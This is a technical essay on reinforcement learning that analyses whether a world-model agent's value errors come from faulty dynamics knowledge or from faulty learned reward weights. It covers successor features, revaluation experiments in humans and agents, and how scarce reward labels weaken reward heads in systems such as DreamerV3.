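Most of the error here comes from the reward weights, so it is fair to call it mainly an error about the objective. But an agent with the correct weights (10, 0) and learned successor features of (0.52, 0.8) would also estimate 5.2. Its error would be entirely one of knowledge, because its successor features predict contact with a coin that isn't there. An experimenter who records only the value head's output cannot distinguish these two agents.

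Assigning the shared part to the knowledge error or the objective error is a matter of convention. Measuring the knowledge error with the learned weights instead of the true ones reduces it from 1.0 to 0.34, and measuring the objective error with the learned successor features reduces it from 4.86 to 4.2. The objective error is larger either way, so the conclusion holds. If the larger part depends on the convention, the split does not identify a main cause.

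Knowledge and objective errors can also cancel. If the knowledge error is +3 and the objective error is −3, the value estimate is correct, so an accurate value head doesn't prove that the agent's predictions or reward weights are right. Similarly, a value-equivalent model can have wrong transitions that leave the values unchanged.

### Measuring the parts in an ordinary agent

Dreamer and MuZero have no successor features. For an agent with a separate dynamics model and reward head, an experimenter with a simulator can estimate them from outside:

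1. Choose features that describe events, and have the simulator record them.
2. Fix a policy and run it many times in the shifted environment from the same starting state. The average discounted total of each feature gives $\psi$.
3. Run the same policy from the same state inside the dynamics model, detect the features in the imagined states, and average them in the same way to get $\psi'$.
4. Take $w$ from the environment's reward rule. For $w'$, fit the reward head's outputs to the features, on states that include coins away from walls and walls without coins.
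5. Compare $\psi'\cdot w'$ with the value head's output.

Step 4 needs the unusual states because the two features are identical everywhere else, and a regression can't separate the weights of identical features. Step 3 needs a detector that reads coins and walls from imagined states, and its mistakes will count as knowledge errors. Testing the detector on states encoded from real images, where the simulator provides the correct answer, shows how large that problem is.

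Step 5 can expose an additional error. Suppose $\psi'\cdot w'$ is 5.2 but the value head outputs 6.0. For this policy, neither the dynamics model nor the reward head accounts for the remaining 0.8. The value head may have fitted its training targets badly or learned them under a different policy. Without this comparison, a report could wrongly attribute the error to the agent's goal or knowledge.

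### What the split requires of the features

The result depends on which features the experimenter chooses. Barreto and colleagues point out that the linear form can represent any reward function, since the reward itself can be one of the features. But if the reward is the only feature, with a weight of 1, then $\psi$ is the true value and the learned $\psi'$ is the estimated value. The weight can't be wrong, so the objective error is 0 for every agent, however badly it misjudges what is rewarded. To be informative, the features have to describe events, such as touching a coin, without encoding whether those events are rewarded.

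The split between knowledge error and objective error depends on the scale of the learned features. If an agent's features double, its successor features double too, as *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) notes, and halving the weights then leaves the value unchanged. Suppose that in the example the agent's internal coin feature is twice as large as the simulator's, and its wall feature half as large. Its learned successor features would be (0.2, 0.4) and its weights (2, 12), which still give 5.2. Comparing these with the true quantities in the simulator's units gives a knowledge error of 2.0, an objective error of 9.72 and a shared part of −6.52. The parts have changed although the agent's estimate and its situation are the same.

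The experimenter can avoid this by expressing all four quantities in one fixed set of features. Converting the true quantities to the agent's units as well gives (0, 0.405) and (5, 0), and the parts return to 1.0, 4.86 and −0.66. Comparing two agents also requires a shared set of features. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) studies forward-backward representations, in which the product of two learned networks estimates how often a policy will visit each state. Applying the same rotation to both networks' outputs leaves the product unchanged, so even a perfect solution is not unique, and two training runs could agree on every prediction but have different internal features.

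A fixed list of features can also be incomplete. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that successor features can express only rewards that are weighted sums of features chosen before training, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such features may miss important aspects of the environment. If the list had a feature for the wall and none for the coin, no choice of weights would give the true reward in the test levels, and part of the error would come from neither knowledge nor objective. The error bound for successor features in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a separate term for this, which vanishes only if the reward is exactly linear in the features. An experimenter can estimate this part of the error by fitting the true reward to the features on test data and measuring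 how much the fit leaves unexplained.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) also calls the choice of features crucial for performance. It cites a comparison of many ways to build features, in which forward-backward representations and Laplacian eigenfunctions (mathematical patterns derived from how states connect) did best on average. Such features may let an agent solve many tasks even if none of them matches an event such as touching a coin, so the features that perform best may be poor ones for explaining an error.

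### The policy inside the successor features

Successor features describe the future under one policy, so the same error in the weights can make the value estimate too high for one policy and too low for another. Suppose the agent in the test level could also reach the coin on its second action, which ends the episode. For a policy that does this, the true successor features are (0.9, 0) and the true value is 9. With learned weights of (4, 6), the estimate is 3.6, an objective error of −5.4. For the policy that runs to the wall, the same weights gave an objective error of +4.86. An agent with these weights would choose the wall, valued at 4.86, over the coin, valued at 3.6, even if it predicted the result of each policy perfectly.

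The true successor features of the wall-running policy contain a 0 for the coin only because training produced a policy that ignores coins. The knowledge part of the value error is therefore an error about what will happen under a policy that the learned objective has already shaped. A perfect critic of that policy would output 0 for running right, and the policy would still miss the coin, so an agent can clearly misgeneralize its goal without any value error.

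For this reason the split should hold the policy fixed, and it is worth computing for at least two policies, the agent's own and one that does the intended task well. A large objective error for the second, coin-seeking policy would show that the agent undervalues the intended outcome, which the error for its own policy cannot show.

### Recent agents with successor features

Researchers use successor features mainly for zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent first learns about an environment without a fixed task, then acts on a given reward function without further training. If the experimenter supplies the true reward and the features can express it, the objective error is zero. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore bounds the agent's shortfall from optimal behaviour using only the error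 in its successor features.

Errors of this kind can be severe. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* trained forward-backward agents on stored experience from a maze task where no policy can earn more than 1,000 points. Their predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, while the resulting policies all earned little. These agents learn without rewards, so a faulty learned objective cannot explain the inflated values. Someone who saw only that the value estimate was far above the actual return might well have blamed a mistaken goal.

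In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) come closest to an experiment on the split between knowledge and objective. They extended successor features so that an agent has separate weights for the reward and the transitions, and a shared learned function that combines with both. The environment is a 3 by 4 grid with a good exit worth +1 and a bad exit worth −1. Each step carries a penalty, and the agent sometimes slips sideways. They trained four kinds of agent, then tested each on 620 combinations of step penalty and slipping probability, supplying the true weights to isolate the effect of the learned function.

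| Agent | What varied in training | Mean value error | States with the optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | step cost and slipping | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Baseline without transition weights | step cost and slipping | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Reward-only version | step cost | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Dynamics-only version | slipping | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The agent that had never seen the step cost vary made the largest value errors but chose the second-highest share of optimal actions. The agent that had never seen slipping vary made smaller value errors but behaved worse. Nikulski and colleagues explain that a wrong value need not change which action has the highest value. The type of change probably matters too, because a wrong step cost shifts the values of all the actions in a state in the same direction and often preserves their order, while a wrong slipping probability changes which route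 is safe.

The environment is tiny, with hand-built features, and the accuracies vary widely across the 620 combinations, so the 4.5-percentage-point difference between the last two agents is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to judge the two kinds of error by how much they contribute to the value. In these tests, unfamiliar rewards led to larger value errors, but unfamiliar dynamics did more harm to the choice of actions.

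Successor features also depend closely on the conditions under which an agent learned them. When Nikulski and colleagues combine successor features learned under one set of transitions with the weights for another, the result is exact only for the next step, because later steps still follow the old transitions. Their bound on the lost reward therefore grows with the mismatch between the two sets of transitions, much as the simulation lemma's bound grows with transition error.

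### Revaluation tests

Psychologists separate a learner's knowledge from its objective without access to its internal quantities. In a revaluation test, the experimenter changes only the rewards or only the transitions in one part of a task, lets the learner experience the change there, and then checks whether its choices change in other parts of the task.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, ran such tests on people. Participants first learned two routes, each a fixed sequence of three states, with one route ending in a larger reward than the other. The experimenters then changed the task and started participants partway along each route, so they saw the change without revisiting the starting states. In the reward condition, the final states swapped rewards. In the transition condition, the rewards stayed the same,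 but each middle state now led to the other route's final state. Finally, participants chose between the two starting states, and in both conditions the one that had been better was now worse.

Different ways of storing knowledge predict different choices. Let the routes be A→C→E, with a reward of 10 at E, and B→D→F, with a reward of 1 at F, and ignore discounting. (These amounts are only for illustration.)

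| Learner | What it stores about A | Value of A after the reward change | Value of A after the transition change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | the value 10 | 10, so it still prefers A | 10, so it still prefers A |
| Successor representation | that A leads to C and E | 1, so it switches to B | 10, so it still prefers A |
| Model-based | that A leads to C, and C to E | 1, so it switches to B | 1, so it switches to B |

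The learner with a successor representation adapts to the reward change because it looks up the new reward at E. It fails after the transition change because its experience from C onwards corrects its predictions for C but not its stored prediction that A leads to E. Momennejad and colleagues found this asymmetry in two behavioural studies, in which people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. People still adapted partly to changed transitions, so a pure successor representation doesn't fully describe them either.

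A person who keeps choosing A after the transition change is right about the rewards of E and F but overvalues A because a stored prediction about events is out of date. The three-part split would attribute the whole error to knowledge. The stored successor features are 1 for E and 0 for F, the true ones are 0 and 1, and with weights of 10 and 1 the error is 10 − 1 = 9. Step 3 assumes the opposite pattern.

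The test gives less evidence about why one kind of change is harder to adapt to. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* used a multi-stage task of this type, with 130 low-risk drinkers in its alcohol-free version, and recorded how often each participant's preferred path changed. For comparison, it simulated a model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. The learning rate is the share of the gap between an old estimate and a new observation that the learner closes each time. After two observations, this learner has closed 99 per cent of the gap for a changed reward and 51 per cent for a changed transition. It could therefore adapt better to new rewards than to new transitions without storing a successor representation. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that how people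 acquire such a representation remains unknown.

Revaluation results measure how well a local correction spreads to other decisions. The component errors of a frozen agent don't measure this, so the two kinds of results concern different senses of "generalize further".

### Revaluation in artificial agents

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) brought this kind of test to deep reinforcement learning. In its Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup, the agent learns a task with two goal locations, T1 and T2, where T1 gives the larger reward. The experimenter then changes the reward at T1 so that T2 becomes the better goal, and lets the agent experience only the zone around T1. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) explains that the agent has to redirect itself towards T2 from most other states without revisiting them. An agent that uses its dynamics model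 well can do this, because the way to reach T2 hasn't changed.

MuZero did better than a simple model-free method on Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, but fell well short of ideal adaptation. Tabular experiments in *The LoCA Regret* suggest an explanation. Including elements of the current policy in a model can speed up learning on a single task but hurts adaptation to local changes. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) tested two more deep model-based methods, and both adapted poorly.

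*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) suggests that old training data, rather than unusually rigid learned objectives, keeps these agents from adapting. Agents such as DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, learn from a store of past experience. After the change, the store still contains many visits to T1 with the old, higher reward, which contradict the new ones. Emptying the store would remove this contradiction but also the agent's experience of the rest of the environment. The paper's method instead removes old samples only when they are close to new ones. In a simulated reaching task, DreamerV2 adapted with this method when the neighbourhood was small enough, and the best setting kept two samples per neighbourhood.

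The reward heads in the two versions of the agent had the same design and differed only in the data they learned from. A failure to adapt to a new reward therefore doesn't show a general weakness of learned goals unless the experimenter has ruled out stale data as the cause.

The original LoCA test also changes only the reward, so it cannot compare adaptation to reward changes with adaptation to transition changes. *Partial Models* adds a version in which the transitions change too, with random rewards. A fair comparison would need one condition for each kind of change, with the same amount of new experience and the same change in the correct value of the starting state. The human experiment is a good template because swapping the rewards and swapping the transitions both exactly reverse the values of the two starting states.

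### Values that depend on the particular level

Even an agent that correctly represents the goal and the general rules of its environment can have a poor value head, because a value may depend on facts about one particular level. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this with Ninja, another Procgen game, in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that always lies to its right. Two levels open with the same arrangement of character, platform and bombs but have different backgrounds. The right action is the same in both, yet a trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50.

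With a discount factor of 0.99, chosen here for illustration, the opening position is worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. The reward weight is 10 in both levels, so the difference comes entirely from the successor feature for reaching the goal, which is about 0.79 in the short level and 0.61 in the long one. The opening screen doesn't show how long the level is, so to predict the values accurately, the critic has to learn something else that identifies the level, such as the background, which happens to be black in the short level and blue in the long one.

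In a new level that has a black background and takes 50 steps, a critic that relies on the background predicts 7.9 instead of 6.1. The error of 1.8 is entirely an error of knowledge about how far away the goal is. Even a critic that ignored the background would be wrong much of the time. If half of the new levels took 24 steps and half took 50, its best prediction from the opening screen would be about 7.0, which is off by about 0.9 in every level. More training data can't remove that error, because the opening screen doesn't show how many steps the level takes.

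Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this memorization in trained agents. When a PPO agent trained on 200 levels advanced through a Ninja level, its value estimates rose almost linearly, as if it had information about how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. Across several games, agents trained on more levels, from 200 to 10,000, scored better on new levels but ended training with a larger value loss. In these experiments, an inaccurate value head would therefore have been a misleading sign of poor generalization.

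The policy and the critic shared a network, which Raileanu and Fergus argued is harmful because features that identify individual levels help the critic but mislead the policy. They gave the critic its own network and trained the policy's network to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average, and it depends less on how many steps remain than the value does. This agent averaged 162 on new levels across the 16 Procgen games, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100. Its critic's estimates still tracked the number of steps, but this no longer harmed the policy.

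Later work supports the view that critics learn about more than reward. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin and McInroe (2025) found that when the actor and critic have separate networks, the critic's network specializes in information about value and dynamics, and the actor's in information relevant to choosing actions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, when the critic's loss dominates a shared network, the features may become good for predicting values but poor for improving the policy.

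An experimenter can check for this cause by training a second critic that also receives the length of the level. If its errors under the shift are much smaller than the original critic's, missing information about the level explains much of the failure. If the errors are about the same, the experimenter has to look for another cause, and the reward weights become a more plausible one.

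## Comparing parts that saw different data

Splitting a value error can show that most of it comes from the reward weights, but not why the agent learned the wrong weights. Step 4 of the inference attributes this to a difference between knowledge and goals. The training data could also be the cause, because the same experience gives a dynamics model and a reward head very different evidence.

"Less data" can mean three things. A part may have low supervision density, meaning few informative training signals per step of experience. Its data may have poor coverage, so that some states, actions or combinations of features are missing. Or the data may fail to identify the right hypothesis, because a wrong one fits every example equally well. More data of the same kind helps with low density, but poor coverage requires data from other situations, and a failure of identifiability requires cases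 where the hypotheses make different predictions.

### Counting labels

Suppose an agent has stored one million transitions. For each one, the dynamics model's target is a 64 by 64 pixel image in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, while the reward head's target is one number. In total, the dynamics model has about 12.3 billion target numbers and the reward head has one million. If the reward is 1 once in 500 steps and 0 otherwise, only 2,000 of the reward targets are non-zero.

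If 2,000 of 1,000,000 transitions have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, a reward head that always outputs 0 is wrong by 1 on those 2,000 transitions, so its mean squared error is 0.002. A head that detects half of the rewards and gives no false alarms has an error of 0.001. A useless head and a perfect one differ by only 0.002, so the average error is not very informative unless the experimenter also reports how many rewards the head detects and how often it predicts one that doesn't come.

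The raw counts exaggerate the gap between the parts. Neighbouring pixels and successive frames are nearly identical, so an image contains far fewer than 12,288 independent facts. Zero rewards are informative too, since a 0 for a bare wall is evidence that walls alone earn nothing. And the reward rule may be so much simpler than the dynamics that 2,000 examples are enough. Low density is therefore a reason to expect a weaker reward head, but we can't infer from it how much weaker.

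Rare events are a problem for dynamics models too. If an enemy attacks once in 500 steps, the dynamics model also has only 2,000 examples of attacks, and getting all of them wrong would hardly change its average image error. Comparing that average with the reward head's success on rare rewards therefore compares common events with rare ones. It is fairer to compare the reward head with a control head trained on an unrewarded fact that is just as rare.

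### Reward heads that miss rewards without any shift

Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, showed that low density can cripple a reward head before any distribution shift. They compared the rewards that DreamerV3 predicted with the true ones in four environments:

- RoboDesk, where a robot arm pushes one block into a bin, pushes another off a table and presses a button, and earns 300 points for each task on top of smaller rewards at every step;
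- Hand, where a simulated hand turns a block to a series of orientations, also for 300 points each;
- Earthmoving, where a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them into a truck;
- Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that gives 1 point the first time the player reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water.

The reward heads failed to predict many of the large, rare rewards. In Crafter, the head missed the reward for most achievements, although the game is deterministic and the player can see everything relevant. In RoboDesk, the head did not reliably detect the second task, so the policy learned the first task and got stuck. In Earthmoving, the head missed the reward for dumping, so the policy often dropped rocks outside the truck.

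Lee and colleagues traced the omissions to timing. The camera often doesn't show exactly when a block touches the bin. If the true reward is 1 and the head predicts it one step late, the head is wrong by 1 on two steps, for a total squared error of 2. Predicting no reward gives a total of 1, so leaving the reward out gives a lower loss.

Compressing the rewards can make this worse. When testing other loss functions, Lee and colleagues first applied a logarithm-like function that turns 300 into about 5.7. Under squared error, if the head can only narrow a reward down to five equally likely steps, its best output at each step is a fifth of 5.7, or 1.14, which converts back to about 2.1 points. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the five predictions add up to about 11 points instead of 300. Under absolute error, the best output is the median, which is 0 at all five steps. In the experiments, the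 omissions persisted with both losses, and absolute error made the agent perform much worse.

To address this, DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before the agent stores it, keeping the total the same. If a reward of 1 becomes nine labels of 1/9, leaving it out now gives a larger total squared error (9/81, or about 0.11) than predicting it one step late (2/81, or about 0.02).

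With this change, the reward heads predicted most of the smoothed rewards. In Crafter, detection improved for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. In RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, with three training runs each, the agents also learned faster and performed better. Smoothing made little difference on two common benchmarks where rewards are easier to predict.

Better detection did not always improve behaviour. In Crafter, both symmetric kinds of smoothing made the agent perform worse than ordinary DreamerV3, apparently because the reward head had to anticipate rewards and often predicted some that never came. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by smoothing in one direction at a time. Of the three variants, spreading rewards only onto later steps worked best, and spreading them only onto earlier steps worked worst.

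They also tested two other explanations in RoboDesk. Larger reward heads, up to six layers of 1,280 units instead of four of 768, made a negligible difference. Oversampling sparse rewards, so that half of the training sequences contained one, helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing. The problem was therefore partly that rewarded examples were scarce, and probably also that the timing of rewards was ambiguous.

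An experimenter who tested such a head only after a shift would blame the shift for the head's failure to predict rewards that it had never predicted. The study shows that a reward head can limit performance even in familiar conditions, and that relabelling the rewards can fix much of the problem. It doesn't show that the dynamics model was accurate, because it gives no comparable error measurement for that model.

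### When the image loss swamps the reward loss

Density matters in a second way when the parts share a network. DreamerV2 weights the image and reward losses equally, but the image loss sums the errors of every pixel and colour. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured a reward loss two orders of magnitude smaller than the image loss. The shared internal state is therefore trained mainly to reconstruct images.

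They varied the weight of the reward loss on three robot tasks: pulling a lever up, pulling a handle sideways and hammering a screw. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 or 100 greatly reduced the experience the agent needed. Removing the image loss gave worse and more erratic results, so rewards alone were not enough to learn from.

In the most useful experiment for judging the thesis, agents learned the lever task from the same fixed set of stored experience, with the same number of reward labels. With the default weight on the reward loss, the model learned a false link between the arm's movements and the lever's. It predicted wrong transitions and wrong rewards, and the agent failed to lift the lever. With a weight of 100, the model's predictions distinguished cases in which the arm really lifted the lever.

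Giving the reward loss more weight corrected an error about events. Measuring only pixel error might have missed it, since a lever takes up little of the image. When a reward head and a dynamics model share a representation, the reward head may fail because the state lacks information it needs. The dynamics model may have the same fault without a noticeable increase in its average error.

HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically. For each loss $L$, it learns a scale $\sigma$ by minimizing

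$$\frac{L}{\sigma} + \log(1+\sigma)$$

so that small losses receive large weights $1/\sigma$. The added 1 keeps the weights from exploding. A loss of 0.01 would get a weight of about 9.5, while full equalization would give it 100. Ma and colleagues report absolute gains of 10 to 69 per cent over Dreamer on visual robot tasks.

### What recent systems do about scarce rewards

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 rebalance the training data. *CyberWorld* (Masukawa, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a Dreamer-style agent that defends computer networks, balances the steps with rewards in each training batch, because rare rewards otherwise add little to the loss. *WMPO* (2025) trains robot policies inside a learned video model and judges their success with a classifier trained on equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful clips. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading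 environmental descriptions* (2025) weights each class of episode by the inverse square root of its frequency. If one episode in 100 is a success, this raises the successes' share of the loss from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, assuming similar losses per episode.

Rebalancing makes the head learn the wrong base rate. In the example with one reward in 500 steps, a classifier trained on equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded steps overstates the odds of reward by a factor of 499. When the true chance of reward is 1 per cent, it would output about 83 per cent. WMPO chooses its success threshold through validation experiments, which can compensate for this, but a planner that adds up the raw outputs would greatly overestimate the total reward.

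*SRPO* (2025) turns sparse rewards into denser ones. It starts from a single success signal at the end of each robot episode, encodes failed attempts with a pretrained world model, and gives them more reward the closer they come to clusters of successful ones. *AirDreamer* (2026), which trains drones to navigate, deliberately keeps the rewards mainly sparse. Two terminal rewards outweigh three small shaping terms, and imagined flights carry the influence of the terminal rewards back to earlier steps.

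Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *WoVR*. Their sparse reward model is a small network that classifies a predicted image as success or failure. The dense one is a large vision-language model adapted to output a progress level from 0 to 10. Policies learned faster at first with the dense model but reached similar final success rates with both. Because the dense model made imagined practice about three times slower, Jiang and colleagues used the sparse one in their main experiments.

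Unlike its sparse reward model, WoVR's dynamics model starts from a pretrained video generator with about 5 billion parameters, which learned how scenes move from video without any of the robot's rewards, and then trains on robot recordings. Dreamer 4 follows a similar order, learning video prediction first and adding a reward head for 20 tasks afterwards. If the reward model of such a system failed first under a shift, we would be comparing a part with far more training data to one trained on a few labelled successes. The dense reward model would be a better match because it also builds on a pretrained network, but Jiang and colleagues compared the two reward models only by how well policies learned on the benchmark tasks and did not test either one separately under a shift.

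### Where a part learned and where the agent uses it

Even a part with dense labels can fail when the agent relies on it in situations that its data don't cover. Divide the possible situations into regions. Let $d(x)$ be the share of training examples in region $x$, $q(x)$ the share of the agent's queries there, and $e(x)$ the part's average error in that region. Then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; C \sum_x d(x)\,e(x), \qquad C = \max_x \frac{q(x)}{d(x)}$$

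The average error in use can be up to $C$ times the average error on the training distribution, where $C$ is the largest ratio of a region's share of queries in use to its share of training examples. If one region supplies 0.1 per cent of the training examples but 20 per cent of a planner's queries, and no other region has a higher ratio, $C$ is 200. An average error of 0.01 in training then allows an average error of 2 in use. If the planner queries a region with no training data, the formula gives no limit on the error.

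Value heads are especially prone to this. A critic trained on an agent's own experience learns about the states the agent's policy reaches. Some planners, such as TD-MPC, learn a value function this way and use it to score action sequences the agent may never have tried.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a critic ranks states outside its policy's path. Their agent plays ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and gets a reward of 1 only if it completes the task. At randomly chosen states, they tried several alternative actions, estimated the chance of success after each from three continuations, and checked whether the critic ranked the resulting states in the same order. It did so for 57 per cent of 195 pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing. Three continuations give a noisy estimate, so the critic may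 have been right in some of the disagreements. It correctly ranked 11 of the 12 clearest pairs, in which every continuation succeeded after one action and none did after the other.

Weak rankings were still useful. The policy proposed four actions at each step. Choosing the one whose real next state had the highest value raised success from 56.9 per cent under majority vote to 70.4 per cent. When a world model predicted the next states, success was 66.4 per cent.

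The world model's accuracy depended just as much on which observations Gao and colleagues tested. Its predictions were exactly right for 99.7 per cent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects. No model could close the whole gap, because earlier observations don't determine what a closed cabinet contains. Overall accuracy would be 92 per cent if a tenth of the test observations revealed new objects, and 63 per cent if half did.

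The world model and the critic had also trained on different data. For these tests, 44 per cent of the world model's 48,000 training transitions came from actions that the policy had proposed but not chosen, while the critic had learned from the path the agent took. Comparing the 99.7 per cent with the 57 per cent therefore would not show that values generalize less far than dynamics.

#### Dynamics models have gaps too

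An agent can collect data in a way that never corrects its dynamics model. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-known result from control theory. If an agent repeatedly fits a model to its data, follows the best policy for that model, and adds the new data, then in the limit the model is guaranteed to match the true dynamics only for the actions that the policy takes.

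Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left one leads to 1 point and the right one to 5, but the agent's dynamics model wrongly predicts a dead end behind the right one. The agent always goes left, so it never collects the observation that would correct the model. Its predictions about the left door are accurate, so a test on its own data would find no errors in the dynamics model.

Mete and colleagues add a term to the dynamics loss that pushes imagined transitions towards higher rewards, so that the agent tries more of the neglected actions. On a benchmark of Atari games, this raised DreamerV3's mean score from 97 to 153 per cent of the human level. Because the term trains the dynamics model to favour higher rewards, the model's errors are no longer a measure of its world knowledge alone.

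WoVR's experiments show how much data coverage can matter when the amount of data is fixed. Jiang and colleagues trained the world model on 2,500 robot trajectories from the original policy, and the improved policy succeeded in 77.5 per cent of trials on two sets of tasks. When 1,000 of the 2,500 came from a partly improved policy instead, the success rate was 82.5 per cent. Increasing the number of original trajectories from 1,500 to 2,500 had added only 1.7 percentage points. Policy success rates measure the world model only indirectly.

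### Cues that the data cannot separate

In the simplified CoinRun example, the rewards determined only the sum of the weights for the coin and the wall. Training on a hundred times as many levels of the same kind would not change that, and neither would multiplying the reward loss by 100, because every pair of weights that adds up to 10 already has a loss of zero.

Now suppose that in a share $\varepsilon$ of the informative examples the agent touches a wall with no coin there and receives nothing. With weights $w_1$ for the coin and $w_2$ for the wall, the average loss becomes

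$$(1-\varepsilon)(10 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \varepsilon\, w_2^2$$

Only $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 = 10$ now reduce the loss to zero, so the data identify the right rule for any $\varepsilon$ above 0. But at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, gradient descent corrects the split between the two weights about 200 times more slowly than it learned their sum. Only 40 of 2,000 informative examples would separate the cues, so training that stops early can leave the wrong rule in place. Even so, Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more often once 2 per cent of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

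An experimenter can use this to tell the causes apart. If reweighting or oversampling the same data repairs the reward head, the data already contained the separating evidence, but the head's training signal was too weak to use it. HarmonyDream is an example of this case, since it removed the false link by increasing the weight of the reward loss on fixed data. If only new data repairs the head, the old data had a gap in coverage or could not identify the rule.

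Predicting images gives the dynamics model some protection against confusing cues that occur together. It has to draw the coin and the wall separately, so one cannot stand in for the other, whereas the reward head has to produce a single number that either cue predicts equally well. A model that predicts images can still confuse two causes that always act together, for example if a robot always pushes a door with the same force on the same floor. But each additional output that depends on the cues in a different way gives training another chance to separate them, whether that output is about facts or goals.

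### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious control is to give both parts the same number of labels. In the example, the experimenter could train the dynamics model on only 2,000 transitions, but it would then probably fail everywhere. Alternatively, the agent could keep collecting experience until the reward head had a million non-zero labels, which would take 500 million transitions. Repeating the 2,000 rewarded examples would give them more weight but add no new events. Even with equal counts, the labels would differ, because the dynamics model predicts an image and the reward head predicts one number. The experimenter could have the dynamics model predict a single quantity, such as the character's position, but it would then no longer be the model that the agent uses.

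Relabelling keeps the experience the same and changes the rewards. In ExoRL (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues let agents explore simulated environments without a task reward, stored the transitions, and then computed a reward of their choice for each one before training new agents on the result. This makes parts easier to compare because the dynamics model and every reward head train on exactly the same states. The experimenter can also choose how often each reward is non-zero. A reward for being in the left half of a room might be non-zero on half of the steps, and a reward for touching a coin on one step in 500. If only the heads with rare rewards fail under distribution shift, rarity is the likely cause.

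Relabelling requires a reward rule that a program can compute from the stored data, which excludes most human judgements. Undirected exploration may also rarely reach complicated outcomes, such as a finished stack of blocks. Relabelling cannot separate a coin from a wall if the stored states always contain both.

An error curve against label count shows more than a single comparison does. Take two agents whose reward heads have the same error in training conditions (the numbers are invented):

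| Non-zero reward labels | Error in training conditions, both agents | Error under the shift, agent A | Error under the shift, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 32,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

At 2,000 labels, both heads appear to generalize poorly. Agent A's head had too few labels. If the dynamics model's comparable error were 0.15, the head's error would fall below it between 8,000 and 32,000 labels. Agent B's error stays flat as labels are added, so its problem is coverage or identifiability, and more of the same data won't solve it.

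This takes 40 training runs instead of five, because there are four label counts, five agents per count and separate curves for the two parts. To reduce the reward data, the experimenter should leave some reward labels out of the loss but keep the transitions, because deleting transitions would also change the dynamics model's data. In a shared network, leaving out labels still changes the representation, as HarmonyDream implies, so the experimenter should report the dynamics error at every label count.

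More varied training contexts address coverage, and can address identifiability if the variation breaks up the correlated cues. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context and Diversity Matter*, using dynamics models that predict the next image in a maze. Two of their datasets had 320 million frames each, one drawn from 32,000 mazes and the other from 128. After giving the models 10,000 steps of context, they scored predictions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality where higher is better. In familiar mazes, the model trained on 128 mazes scored slightly higher, 26.0 against 25.1. In new mazes, the model trained on 32,000 mazes scored 24.7 against 21.5, which corresponds to roughly half the squared pixel error.

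The same logic applies to rewards, although Wang and colleagues trained no reward model. Two thousand coins spread over two thousand levels provide as many labels as two thousand coins in ten levels, but the head is much more likely to learn from them that the background is irrelevant. However, in a pole-balancing task, the model trained on thousands of variants predicted better than one trained on four only after it had more than about ten steps of context. More diverse training can also remove the shift that the experimenter wanted to study, because the test conditions may no longer be new to the model.

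### Whether scarce feedback is part of the thesis

A defender of the thesis can object that these controls remove the imbalance in data that the thesis is about. As Kumar argued, the world supplies information about events at every step but information about goals only rarely, so an experiment that gives the reward head as many labels as the dynamics model tests a situation that no developer will face.

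The reply is fair if the claim is about systems as people build them. WMPO, SRPO and CyberWorld all had to compensate for scarce success signals, even though the tasks were simple enough for a program to score. The reply is stronger when denser feedback would change the goal. AirDreamer kept its rewards sparse partly to avoid reward hacking and imposing human preferences about how to navigate. WoVR creates dense rewards by interpolation, labeling the steps before a success by how close in time they are to it. These rewards give the policy more frequent feedback but no new information about what counts as success.

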